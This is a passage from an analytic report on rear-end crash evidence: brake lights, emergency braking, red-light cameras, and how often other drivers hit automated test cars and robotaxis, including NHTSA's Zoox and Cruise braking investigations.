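*Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) used insurance claims and found a similar figure, 5% fewer rear-end collisions between 1986 and 1991. NHTSA had previously credited the light with an 11.3% reduction in 1987, but Kahane and Hertz showed that this analysis had overcorrected for age by assuming a straight-line trend.

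### Why the effect shrank

The usual explanation is that the centre light caught the attention of the drivers behind when few cars had one, and that they began to ignore it as it became common. The fall in the light's effect from about 35% in the trials to 8.5% in 1987 is weak evidence for this, because the trials counted crashes reported by the fleets' own drivers, while the later figures come from the police. The fall from 8.5% to 4.3% is better evidence, because the states and the method stayed the same.

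The pattern of crashes fits too. In 1987, the light seemed to work best in pile-ups of three or more vehicles, perhaps because drivers could see it through the windows of the car between. In 1989–95, it prevented 5.5% of rear impacts in two-vehicle crashes and 2.5% in larger ones. Kahane and Hertz suggest that a light two cars ahead is easier to ignore than one directly in front, and that taller vehicles and tinted glass had started to block the view. The light also prevented 6.1% of rear impacts away from traffic signals but 1.8% near them, where drivers have more to look at.

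The odd year is 1986, when the light was newest but prevented only 5.1% of rear impacts. With the wider confidence intervals in the table, the difference from 1987 could just about be due to chance. Novelty is still the best explanation for the later decline. It is also a reason for caution about early figures for any unfamiliar vehicle, because other drivers may hit it at a different rate once they are used to it.

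Kahane and Hertz estimated that, even at 4.3% effectiveness, the light would prevent between 92,000 and 137,000 police-reported crashes a year once every car and light truck had one. It would also save $655 million in property damage, at a cost of about $206 million (both in 1994 dollars). However, it had little or no effect on fatal rear impacts, so it did not prevent crashes of every severity at the same rate.

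These figures are now dated, and later research on brake lights is less conclusive. NHTSA compared crashes before and after 17 models switched to LED brake lights, and the overall result was favourable because of popular cars such as the Honda Accord. But all 17 models changed their rear lighting layout or their whole design at the same time, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the LEDs.

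### Emergency braking and the car behind

Forward collision warning alerts drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes for them. Unlike a brake light, AEB mainly protects against crashes for which the driver of the equipped car would be blamed. But it can also change how the car brakes in front of other drivers.

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, looked at both sides of this using police-reported crashes in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. Her rates are per insured vehicle year, not per mile. Forward collision warning, alone or with AEB, was an optional extra, so she compared cars that had it with the same models without it. Volvo's low-speed AEB system, which worked at up to 19 miles an hour and braked without a warning, was standard, so she compared Volvos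 that had it with other companies' midsize luxury cars and SUVs.

Equipped cars ran into other vehicles 27% less often with warning alone, 43% less often with low-speed automatic emergency braking (AEB) and 50% less often with warning and AEB together. Other drivers hit them from behind 13% less often with warning alone and 12% less often with low-speed AEB, but 20% more often with warning and AEB together.

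Suppose a group of cars without any of these systems strikes 100 vehicles from behind and is struck from behind 100 times.

| System | Striking | Struck | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| Warning alone | 73 | 87 | 160 | −20% |
| Low-speed AEB | 57 | 88 | 145 | −28% |
| Warning with AEB | 50 | 120 | 170 | −15% |

Of the three systems, warning with AEB is the most effective at preventing at-fault crashes but, on these figures, the least effective at reducing rear-end crashes overall. It still prevents more rear-end crashes than it adds. That net reduction would disappear only if other drivers hit unequipped cars two and a half times as often as those cars hit other vehicles. The ratio could plausibly be somewhat above one, though, because these cars were fairly new, and rear impacts make up a larger share of new cars' crashes.

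The 20% estimate is uncertain. Cicchino's abstract gives no confidence interval for it and does not describe it as statistically significant. The three systems were fitted to different sets of cars, and the Volvo comparison is between different models, so the order of the totals could easily be wrong.

The cause is also uncertain. A car that brakes late and hard by itself leaves the driver behind less room to stop, which would explain an increase. Some equipped cars must also have stopped just short of a crash and then been hit by a driver who would have hit them even if they had crashed. But low-speed AEB also brakes abruptly, and cars with it were struck at a lower rate. Nearly all cars with optional systems also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and might separately affect the traffic behind.

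The figures for crashes in which the study cars struck another vehicle became much better known than those for crashes in which they were struck. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) explained that its headline results left out crashes in which the study cars were only struck, because nobody would expect the systems to prevent those. That is a fair way to test whether AEB prevents the crashes it is meant to prevent, but it cannot reveal a side effect on the cars behind. A count of at-fault crashes would have left out almost exactly the same crashes. Even Scanlon and colleagues, in their guide to comparing crash rates, quote Cicchino's figures for striking crashes without those for struck crashes.

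### Newer evidence on emergency braking

Later studies have confirmed the benefit on a large scale. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share safety data, linked 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49%, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 48% to 50% and reports that the reduction grew from 46% for 2015–17 models to 52% for 2021–23 models. These figures cover only crashes in which the equipped car struck the vehicle ahead.

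PARTS used *quasi-induced exposure*, a method that uses another type of crash as a stand-in for mileage, much as Kahane and Hertz did. In AEB research, the stand-in is often the type of crash that Cicchino found had increased. For example, *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023), a study of pickup trucks, compared how often pickups hit the vehicle ahead with how often other drivers hit them from behind.

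This works if AEB doesn't change how often equipped vehicles are struck. If AEB raises that rate, the method hides the increase and exaggerates the benefit. Suppose AEB halves the striking rate and raises the struck rate by 20%. The ratio of striking to struck crashes falls to 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 42% of its original value, so the study reports a 58% reduction in striking crashes instead of 50%. (*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) acknowledges the same possible bias for automated vehicles that brake abruptly.) The pickup study also calculated striking rates per registered vehicle, which avoids the exaggeration but still does not measure how often other drivers hit the pickups.

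The newest research to separate the two roles is about who gets hurt once a crash has happened. Anowar and colleagues examined 2,273 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in Texas between 2023 and 2025, using each vehicle's identification number to determine which safety systems it had. They modelled both drivers' injuries together because a harder impact is worse for both.

Neither forward collision warning nor AEB, on either vehicle, was associated with a driver's chance of injury. But when the striking vehicle had electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in hard braking or swerving, the struck driver's probability of injury was 3.6 to 7.3 percentage points lower. A count of at-fault crashes would miss this benefit to the other driver, because the crash still happens and the same driver is still to blame. These are associations, though, and cars with stability control may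 differ in other ways. The sample also contains only crashes that AEB failed to prevent, so it can't show whether AEB makes other drivers hit a car more often.

### Red-light cameras

Red-light cameras photograph cars that run red lights, so that the authorities can fine their owners. Some drivers who would have gone through now stop, some of them suddenly. The cameras ought to prevent right-angle crashes, in which a car is hit from the side as it crosses the intersection, but they cause more rear-end crashes.

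The most influential American study is the Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005), which covered 132 intersections in seven cities and counties. Cities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those places have just had bad luck. Crashes there would fall the next year even without a camera, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*, so a simple comparison of crashes before and after the cameras would have been misleading.

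The researchers dealt with this using an *empirical Bayes* method. They estimated how many crashes to expect at similar intersections with the same amount of traffic, then combined this estimate with each intersection's own record to predict what would have happened without a camera. After a very bad year, an intersection's prediction therefore falls between its own record and the average for its type. The researchers also tracked about 50 intersections without traffic lights in each area to allow for general trends over time.

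| Type of crash | Predicted without cameras | Recorded with cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle | 1,542 | 1,163 | −24.6% |
| Right-angle with definite injury | 351 | 296 | −15.7% |
| Rear-end | 2,521 | 2,896 | +14.9% |
| Rear-end with definite injury | 131 | 163 | +24.0% |

At 132 intersections with cameras, there were 379 fewer right-angle crashes and 375 more rear-end crashes, a net reduction of only four. The change in injuries was more favourable, with 55 fewer right-angle crashes and 32 more rear-end crashes causing definite injury. But the estimate for rear-end injury crashes is imprecise. Its standard error is 11.6 percentage points, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 47%.

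Counting only the crashes in which the driver in front was at fault would have made the cameras look much better. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone is normally at fault, but one who stops at the light and is hit from behind normally isn't. The count would therefore have shown most of the decrease of 379 right-angle crashes and none of the increase of 375 rear-end crashes. It would still have led to the correct conclusion that the cameras are worthwhile, but only because the omitted rear-end crashes turned out to be less serious.

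### Weighing crashes by cost

To measure how much less serious rear-end crashes were, the researchers estimated the cost of each crash in 2001 dollars. Crashes with an injury cost $64,468 on average if they were right-angle and $53,659 if they were rear-end. Without an injury, rear-end crashes cost more, at $11,463 compared with $8,673. Rear-end injuries were expensive partly because what the police record as a minor injury often turns out to be whiplash.

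Right-angle and rear-end crashes differ more in how often they injure people. Among the crashes predicted without cameras, 23% of right-angle crashes involved a definite injury, compared with 5% of rear-end crashes. Dividing the predicted costs by the predicted number of crashes gives an average of about $43,000 for a right-angle crash and $27,500 for a rear-end crash.

The intersections had cameras for a combined total of about 370 years. Over that time, right-angle crashes cost $18.5 million less than predicted and rear-end crashes cost $5.9 million more. Including a small saving on other crashes, the net saving was $14.4 million, or about $39,000 per intersection per year. Because some areas record few crashes without injuries, the researchers repeated the calculation with injury crashes only and found a saving of about $50,000 per intersection per year.

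The saving is real but modest. In two of the seven areas, the remaining right-angle crashes seemed slightly more severe than before. The Federal Highway Administration estimated that this increase, if it was not due to chance, could reduce the saving by about $4 million.

An average benefit also doesn't justify a camera at every traffic light. In this study, right-angle crash costs fell by 27.7% and rear-end crash costs rose by 8.5%. If those percentages and the average costs per crash held everywhere, a camera would raise total crash costs at any intersection with more than about five rear-end crashes for every right-angle one. The intersections in the study had 1.6. The researchers found the greatest benefits where right-angle crashes were common relative to rear-end ones.

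### What later camera studies found

Later work supports the same trade-off. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, a systematic review, combined 16 studies and found 19% more rear-end crashes, with a confidence interval of 9% to 31%. Hu and Cicchino (2025), in *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras*, combined 35 studies and found 21% more rear-end crashes and 10% more rear-end injury crashes. Across all crash types, crashes fell by 7% and injury crashes by 19%.

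The 2005 study included too few deaths to provide much evidence about how cameras affect fatal crashes. According to IIHS's *Red light running*, large cities with cameras had a 14% lower rate of fatal crashes at traffic lights than expected from a comparison with other cities. IIHS's *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016) reports that the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes was 30% higher in cities that had switched their cameras off. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment because cities choose whether to have cameras, but they measure fatal crashes directly, and a count dominated by minor rear-end collisions is least informative about those.

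IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) reports that 343 American communities still use the cameras, down by more than a third since 2012. Opponents often cite the extra rear-end crashes, but this objection may matter less as automatic emergency braking (AEB) spreads. Hu and Cicchino estimated that if every vehicle had AEB, cameras would increase rear-end crashes by 13.5% instead of 21%.

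That estimate assumes that AEB-equipped cars hit others at traffic lights 36% less often, which leaves 64% of the 21%, or about 13.5%. It also assumes that AEB is as effective against the crashes that cameras cause as against other rear-end crashes at traffic lights. If sudden stops are harder for AEB to handle, the improvement will be smaller.

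## California's test fleets, 2014 to 2020

Red-light cameras cause rear-end crashes by making drivers stop where the driver behind expects them to keep going. Early automated cars may have caused them the same way, because they came to a full stop at stop signs and before turning right on red, where many people only slow down. California collected the first data that could show whether other drivers hit automated cars more often. Since September 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report every crash, however slight, within ten days. They must also report each year how many miles their software has driven. The test cars carried trained drivers who could take over at any moment.

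### How the companies read the crash reports

Google, whose project became Waymo in 2016, did most of the early testing. According to Chris Urmson, who ran the project, one of its Lexus cars came to a green light on 1 July 2015 with traffic backed up on the far side (Fortune, 2015). The Lexus and two other cars stopped to avoid blocking the intersection, and another driver hit the Lexus from behind. Urmson wrote that other people were hitting Google's cars "surprisingly often". *Google's Self-Driving Cars Crash 'Surprisingly Often'* (Weiss, 2015) reports 14 crashes since 2009, 11 of them rear-end. Urmson found this record encouraging because Google's cars had caused none of the crashes.

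That October, a Google spokesperson said its cars had "not once" caused a collision. The claim held until early 2016, when a Google car steering around sandbags hit the side of a bus. In 2017, General Motors, which owned Cruise, told ConsumerAffairs that none of its 13 crashes that year was the automated car's fault (*Autonomous car companies report getting rear-ended in most crashes, blame driver error*). The news site Axios then reviewed the state's reports from 2014 to 2018 and, according to Fortune (2018), found 62 crashes with the software driving and blamed humans for 61.

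In 24 of those 62 crashes, the automated car was standing still. It's very hard to be at fault while standing still, so those crashes were likely to be counted as the other driver's fault, even if the automated car had stopped somewhere strange. The state's reports also don't assign blame, as Beene pointed out in *It’s No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can’t Hear You*. Anyone counting faults had to work from a short description written by the company.

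Beene quotes an industry analyst's explanation for the crashes: "They're odd and that's why they get hit." Koopman suggested much the same to ConsumerAffairs.

### Early comparisons with human drivers

Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, counted 11 crashes in 1.2 million miles, almost all driven by Google. That is 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.9 for American drivers. The automated cars were not at fault in any of the 11.

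The two rates measure different things. Google had to report slight contacts, while the human rate of 1.9 covers only crashes in police files and counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Schoettle and Sivak raised the human rate to 4.1 to allow for unreported crashes, but the higher figure still left out bumps too slight to meet the police threshold. The automated cars had only 11 crashes, so their confidence interval was wide, from 4.5 to 16.3, and just overlaps the human one of 3.5 to 4.7.

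In eight of the 11 crashes, another driver rear-ended the automated car. That is 73%, while rear-end crashes made up 48% of collisions between vehicles nationally. Wieczner (2015), in *Study*, reported that automated cars were "rear-ended 50% more often", but that figure compares shares of crashes, not rates. Eight crashes in 1.2 million miles means the automated cars were rear-ended 6.6 times per million miles. The national rate is about 1.3 rear-end crashes per million miles, if the allowance for unreported crashes applies equally to rear-end crashes. On those figures, which are still mismatched, other drivers rear-ended the automated cars at about five times the national rate.

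In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) reviewed 26 reports and judged the automated car not at fault in 22. They also calculated that the test fleets went 42,017 miles between crashes and human drivers went 500,000, but this comparison has the same problems. Two of the 26 crashes left no damage on either vehicle, and in four a person was driving the test car.

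Rear-end crashes made up 62% of the 26 crashes, about double the usual share. Favarò and colleagues attribute this to automation preventing most other kinds of crash. That is possible, but the share would also rise if rear-end crashes became more common, and only crash rates can distinguish the two explanations.

Teoh and Kidd calculated those rates in 2017, using a benchmark from instrumented cars that included minor collisions. Google's cars had 9.7 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 27.6 for the human drivers. Google's cars were struck 7.1 times per million miles and the human drivers 2.7 times, which leaves 2.6 other crashes for Google and 24.9 for the humans. So both explanations were right. Google's cars had far fewer crashes of other kinds, but other drivers ran into them more than twice as often. A count of at-fault crashes would have shown the reduction in other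 crashes but missed the higher rate of being struck.

A weakness of the human figures was that more than half of the drivers in the instrumented cars were under 25 or over 74. *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (2016), which Google sponsored, used data from the same cars but adjusted for age. This lowered the human rate for all crashes from 26.8 to 20.2 per million miles, still well above Google's 8.8.

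### Goodall's study

*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) extended the comparison of struck rates to every company testing in California. Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, read 256 crash reports covering October 2014 to March 2020, when the pandemic halted testing. In 31 crashes that companies had marked as manual, the software had been driving until just before the impact, so he counted them as automated. He tried to grade the crashes by severity but gave up, because the price of a broken sensor, or whether someone had a sore neck the next day, could change a crash's grade.

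For human drivers, Goodall used the same instrumented cars as Teoh and Kidd. They belonged to more than 3,500 volunteers, who drove 33.6 million miles between 2012 and 2014 in a federal study. When the sensors registered something unusual, or the driver pressed a button, analysts examined the video. To make the volunteers resemble the country's drivers, Goodall gave each age group a weight, equal to its share of licensed drivers divided by its share of the volunteers:

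human struck rate = sum of (weight × struck crashes) ÷ sum of (weight × miles)

People aged 16 to 24 made up 37% of the volunteers but only 12% of licensed drivers, so each of their crashes and miles counts as 0.32. People aged 40 to 54 made up 12% of the volunteers and 28% of licensed drivers, so each of their crashes and miles counts as 2.33.

The result was 3.6 per million miles, higher than Teoh and Kidd's unweighted 2.7, although weighting had lowered the rate for all crashes. Perhaps very young and very old drivers are more likely to hit things than to be hit. Goodall also counted impacts that followed a first collision, which may explain some of the difference.

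| | Struck per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All automated test cars | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Waymo | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Cruise | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, business areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

Other drivers rear-ended the automated cars nearly five times as often as they rear-ended the average human driver. There was no clear trend over the years.

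### How much of the difference was the place

The rate at which human drivers were struck varied more than that from one setting to another. It was 0.6 per million miles in ordinary residential areas and 7.6 in business areas, which have shops or offices but are less dense than downtown. The test cars spent little time on quiet streets. Nearly all of Cruise's crashes were in downtown San Francisco, and most of Waymo's were along commercial roads around suburban Mountain View.

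Waymo's struck rate was 37% higher than that of human drivers in business areas, rather than nearly three times as high. Waymo's rate of 10.4 is above the human confidence interval's upper limit of 9.4, although Goodall writes that it lies within the interval. The two rates' confidence intervals do overlap, but that can happen even when a difference is statistically significant. A rough calculation from the crash counts puts the ratio of the two rates between 0.96 and 1.94. That range barely includes 1, which would mean equal rates, so the difference could still be due to chance, as Goodall concludes.

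Cruise's rate is much harder to explain by location. It is more than six times the human rate in urban areas, and its whole interval lies above the human one. But the human rate is based on only about five crashes, and "urban" includes many places that are easier to drive in than downtown San Francisco. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars there had 39 times as many interactions with other road users as in suburban Phoenix. Goodall concluded that he could not rule out location as the whole explanation.

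The human urban rate may also be too low. Goodall used a random sample of video clips to estimate how far the volunteers drove in each setting. If 20% of the clips showed urban streets, he assigned those streets 20% of the miles. But if each clip represents an equal amount of time, this method overstates the miles driven in slow city traffic and so understates the crash rate there.

### Stopped cars and moving cars

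Goodall then looked for signs that the cars' own driving was to blame. He reasoned that a driver who hits a moving car may have been surprised by how it slowed, and one who hits a stopped car may have been surprised by where or when it stopped.

| Struck per million miles | While stopped | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test cars | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Human drivers, business areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |
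| Human drivers, urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |

(The two rates for business areas add up to 8.3 instead of the 7.6 given earlier, so at least one of the published figures is slightly off.)

Moving automated cars were struck at a rate close to that of human drivers in similar places, but stopped ones were struck at about five times the rate of human drivers in business areas. The automated cars were hit about equally often while moving and while stopped, whereas for human drivers, hits while stopped were much rarer. Goodall therefore suspected that the cause was when and where the automated cars stopped, more than how they braked.

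Some of the crash reports fit his explanation. Beene describes two Waymo prototypes that other drivers hit at the same Mountain View intersection within a month in 2016. Both were about to turn right but stopped to give way. Pokorny and Høye (2022), in *Descriptive analysis of reports on autonomous vehicle collisions in California*, cite an earlier finding that automated cars often braked abruptly as a light turned yellow, when the driver behind expected them to go through. At yellow lights, though, both the decision to stop and the hard braking could have surprised the driver.

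Crashes caused by hard braking are difficult to separate from other crashes with stopped cars, because a car that brakes too hard may already be stationary when the car behind reaches it. In the earlier example with a driver 16 metres behind, the front car brakes from 30 miles an hour at 8 m/s² and stops after 1.7 seconds. The driver behind hits it about 0.4 seconds later. Gentler braking would have prevented the crash, but it would probably still count as a crash with a stopped car. Hard braking would therefore also be expected to produce a high struck rate for stopped cars.

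It could also come from ordinary stops. A stopped car covers no distance, so its struck rate per mile depends on how often it stops:

struck while stopped per mile = stops per mile × chance of a hit at each stop

If test cars on city streets stopped five times as often per mile as the volunteers did in business areas, their rate would be five times as high even with every stop as safe as a human driver's. Neither the state's reports nor Goodall's benchmark gives the number of stops. Goodall wanted to compare crashes at stop signs and during right turns on red, but the human data didn't record these separately.

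### Two fleets with opposite patterns

Waymo and Cruise differed greatly in how often their cars were struck from behind while moving, which is lost when their crashes are combined. Waymo's cars were struck from behind 47 times, 37 of them while stopped. Cruise's cars were struck 67 times, 20 of them while stopped. Applying these shares to each company's rate of being struck from behind gives Waymo about 8 crashes per million miles while stopped and 2 while moving. The same calculation gives Cruise about 13 while stopped and 31 while moving.

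Waymo's moving cars were struck at a lower rate than human drivers in business areas, and its stopped cars at a much higher one. That fits Goodall's suspicion. But Cruise's moving cars were struck at more than four times the rate of human drivers in urban areas, so the way they moved or slowed, or San Francisco's traffic, may also have contributed. The finding that moving automated cars were hit about as often as human-driven ones is an average of the two fleets and isn't true of either.

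The human urban figures are based on roughly five crashes, too few to determine what was wrong with Cruise. None of those crashes happened to a stopped car, which gives the rate of 0.0. But if the true share of crashes that happen to stopped cars were the same as in business areas, about one in five, there would be a one in three chance of seeing none.

### Test drivers and trivial bumps

In 18 of the 122 rear-end crashes that Goodall counted as automated, the test driver had taken over from the software just before the impact. Excluding those crashes lowers Cruise's struck rate from 43.6 to 33.1, but Waymo's only from 10.4 to 10.2. It isn't clear that they should be excluded, since a test driver may have taken over because the software was making a mistake.

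In other cases the test driver may have made a crash more likely. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016) describes a Lexus that began braking for a pedestrian at a crosswalk in Mountain View. The test driver took over and braked harder, and a driver merging in behind ran into the car. In Waymo's simulation of the event, the software braked slightly less hard and stopped safely, a little closer to the crosswalk. Waymo called its driver "100% correct" but said that nobody could know whether the gentler stop would have prevented the crash.

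Many of the collisions were also minor. Beene mentions that another driver hit a Cruise car as the Cruise pulled away from a light at less than one mile an hour. The state required a report of any damage, but such a bump might not have triggered the sensors in a volunteer's car, and the volunteer might not have pressed the button. If so, the recorded rate at which human drivers were struck is too low, perhaps especially for stopped cars, which are easy to bump in a queue. Goodall cautioned that a high crash rate doesn't necessarily mean a vehicle is dangerous, because many minor crashes may be better than a few severe ones.

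Drivers may also have treated the test cars differently because they recognised them. Schoettle told Government Technology that people around Google's base wanted to get in front of the cars, in case one stopped unexpectedly. Favarò and colleagues compared Google's rounded prototype, whose front looked like a face, with its converted Lexus cars to see whether appearance had an effect. The prototype went 40,322 miles between crashes and the Lexus 54,153. With 10 crashes for one and 12 for the other, that difference could easily be chance. Other drivers could also recognise both as Google's.

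Later California reports continued the pattern. Pokorny and Høye examined 208 crashes from 2021 and the first half of 2022. When the software was driving, the odds that the automated car was at fault were 78% lower than in the other crashes, but the odds of a rear-end crash were nearly five times as high. They warned that their judgements of fault might favour the automated cars because those judgements relied on the companies' reports. Waymo's driverless cars have since done better. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that they were struck at a rate 40% below that of human drivers from 2021 to 2024, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

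## Federal investigations of robotaxis that brake unexpectedly

Companies testing in California used their crash reports to blame the drivers who hit their cars from behind. Similar reports of rear-end crashes led NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which looks for dangerous faults in vehicles, to investigate the robotaxis of two companies, Cruise and Zoox, between 2022 and 2025.

### Two motorcyclists and a braking Zoox

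Amazon's Zoox was testing its software in Toyota Highlanders with a safety driver on board. Zoox reported that on 24 April 2024, one Highlander was driving itself in Las Vegas when it braked "unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist alongside. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another Highlander and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which led to a crash between the two.

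Two motorcyclists who ran into the back of Zoox vehicles had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024). An insurer would normally start by blaming the motorcyclists, but NHTSA opened an investigation of the Zoox software on 10 May.

In *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), NHTSA told Zoox that the danger was "particularly acute" for people behind the car who could not reasonably anticipate the braking or react to it. The agency asked for every collision in which the Zoox car had braked for a road user whose front end was not ahead of the car's own. This excludes braking for a child in the road ahead, which can be justified even if it causes a rear-end crash.

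Zoox restricted its cars the day after each crash, while it worked on the software. It updated its test cars in July and its driverless robotaxis in November. The recall came only in March 2025, and all 258 vehicles it covered already had the new software.

NHTSA closed the case on 31 March. It concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox vehicles had "contributed to" four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused an injury. The Standing General Order did not require Zoox to report one of the four, so a count based on reports made under the order would have missed it.

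### What makes something a safety defect

Federal law requires a company to recall and repair vehicles that have a safety defect. It defines safety as protecting the public from unreasonable risk of crashes due to a vehicle's design, construction or performance. A whole group of vehicles can therefore be defective before any of them has crashed, whereas a court considers negligence after somebody has been hurt, to decide whether one person's conduct on one occasion calls for compensation.

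A vehicle may still be defective when other people's bad behaviour contributes to a crash. In a 1975 case about General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels broke, a federal appeals court held that a defect can include failures that result from foreseeable abuse by the owner, such as overloading. The ruling concerned owners rather than other drivers, but tailgating is at least as foreseeable as overloading.

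The arguments are therefore about how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. Zoox described in its filing how the two motorcyclists were riding, but its case against a recall didn't depend on blaming them. It argued that the situations were rare and the crashes minor, so the risk was not unreasonable. Zoox never accepted that the software was defective, and said it filed the recall in light of NHTSA's position and to promote transparency. So the recall didn't settle how much needless braking the law allows.

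NHTSA also did not decide whether Zoox's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. It asked for the company's monthly mileage, but its closing summary contains no crash rate. A fleet could have a braking defect and still crash less often than human drivers do.

### Cruise and the car approaching from behind

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had a similar problem earlier. NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2022) describes three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard because someone was approaching quickly from behind, and that person then hit it. Two people were injured. Braking in that situation makes a collision more likely because it leaves the driver behind less room to stop.

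NHTSA also looked into Cruise cars that stopped and stayed where they were, sometimes in a traffic lane. It grouped this problem with the braking problem because both turned the cars into "unexpected roadway obstacles". In the cases it reviewed, no stranded car had caused a crash or an injury. This is only weak evidence against Goodall's suspicion that where and when automated cars stopped mattered more than how they braked, because a car stranded in a lane is different from one pausing at a stop sign.

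By the time NHTSA closed its Cruise investigation in August 2024, it had data on 7,632 occasions when Cruise's software braked hard. NHTSA concluded in *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. That is about one crash for every 760 hard stops, but the count includes justified stops, so the ratio doesn't measure the danger of needless braking. For Zoox, NHTSA had asked about any braking above 0.4 g. That threshold is slightly below the 4 m/s² braking in the stopping-distance example, where the driver 16 metres behind avoided a crash.

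Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its cars, again after updating it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes of the unexpected braking. The software could misjudge where a vehicle following closely was about to go, the sensors could lose precision when that vehicle was very near, or the software could react to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the vehicle behind.

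Cruise said it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and had filed the recall to resolve the case. It had found eight crashes that might be related, not ten. It also told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. That is the right sort of comparison, but the recall report doesn't include the data, and a low rate per mile would not be enough to show that the braking caused fewer crashes. A person who brakes for no reason may have an empty road behind them. The first two of Cruise's causes arose only when somebody was close behind, so its cars were liable to brake when they were most likely to be hit from behind.

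### Needless braking without a crash

Whether anyone is close behind also helps explain why NHTSA closed a much bigger investigation, of 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years, without a recall. These cars have driver assistance rather than automated driving, so a person must supervise them at all times. Thousands of owners complained of phantom braking. The car typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface, and the driver overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

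NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reported no collisions and a low demonstrated hazard, because the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. At 65 miles an hour, a driver following two seconds behind has 58 metres. If the Tesla ahead loses 20 miles an hour over three seconds and the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres, which leaves five more seconds to react. A tailgater would have far less time. NHTSA noted that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

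Unexpected braking has had worse consequences in trucks. In 2025, NHTSA moved to a more detailed stage of an investigation into Daimler trucks whose automatic emergency braking came on by mistake. It had reviewed 347 reports that might be related, of which 24 involved a crash and one a death. Trucks of the same models and years with a different braking system had a significantly lower rate of claims, which suggests that the braking system caused the problem.

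Waymo's cars also sometimes stop where they shouldn't. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* discusses a freeway crash in which the Waymo had stopped just after an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. In Miami, a passenger wrote on Reddit that their Waymo had reached the edge of its permitted area, slammed on its brakes and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes. Several drivers had to swerve, but nobody crashed, so the incident would not count toward an involvement rate.

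### Are half of the crashes due to phantom braking?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser at NHTSA, thinks phantom braking is a much more general problem. She studied more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California between December 2021 and November 2023. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), another vehicle hit the automated car from behind in nearly half of them, about twice the share for human drivers. The study is probably Cummings and Bauchwitz's *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*.

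Cummings blames the unexpected braking on software detecting objects that aren't there. She argues that companies are too quick to accuse the driver behind of not paying attention, when that driver may have left a reasonable gap and been surprised by a needless stop.

Like Favarò's figure for the early California fleets, hers is a share of crashes, not a rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings herself writes that self-driving cars seem to have "roughly twice the rate" of rear-end collisions. The two are related by

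struck rate = struck share × total crash rate

The fleets in this table are invented. All three have double the human share.

| Per million miles | Struck from behind | Other crashes | Struck share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Fleet A | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Fleet B | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Fleet C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |

Other drivers hit fleet A's vehicles three times as often as they hit human-driven vehicles, fleet B's equally often, and fleet C's 40% less often. If the share of crashes in which another driver hits the vehicle is twice as high for a fleet as for human drivers, the fleet's vehicles are hit more often than human-driven ones only if the fleet's total crash rate is more than half the human rate.

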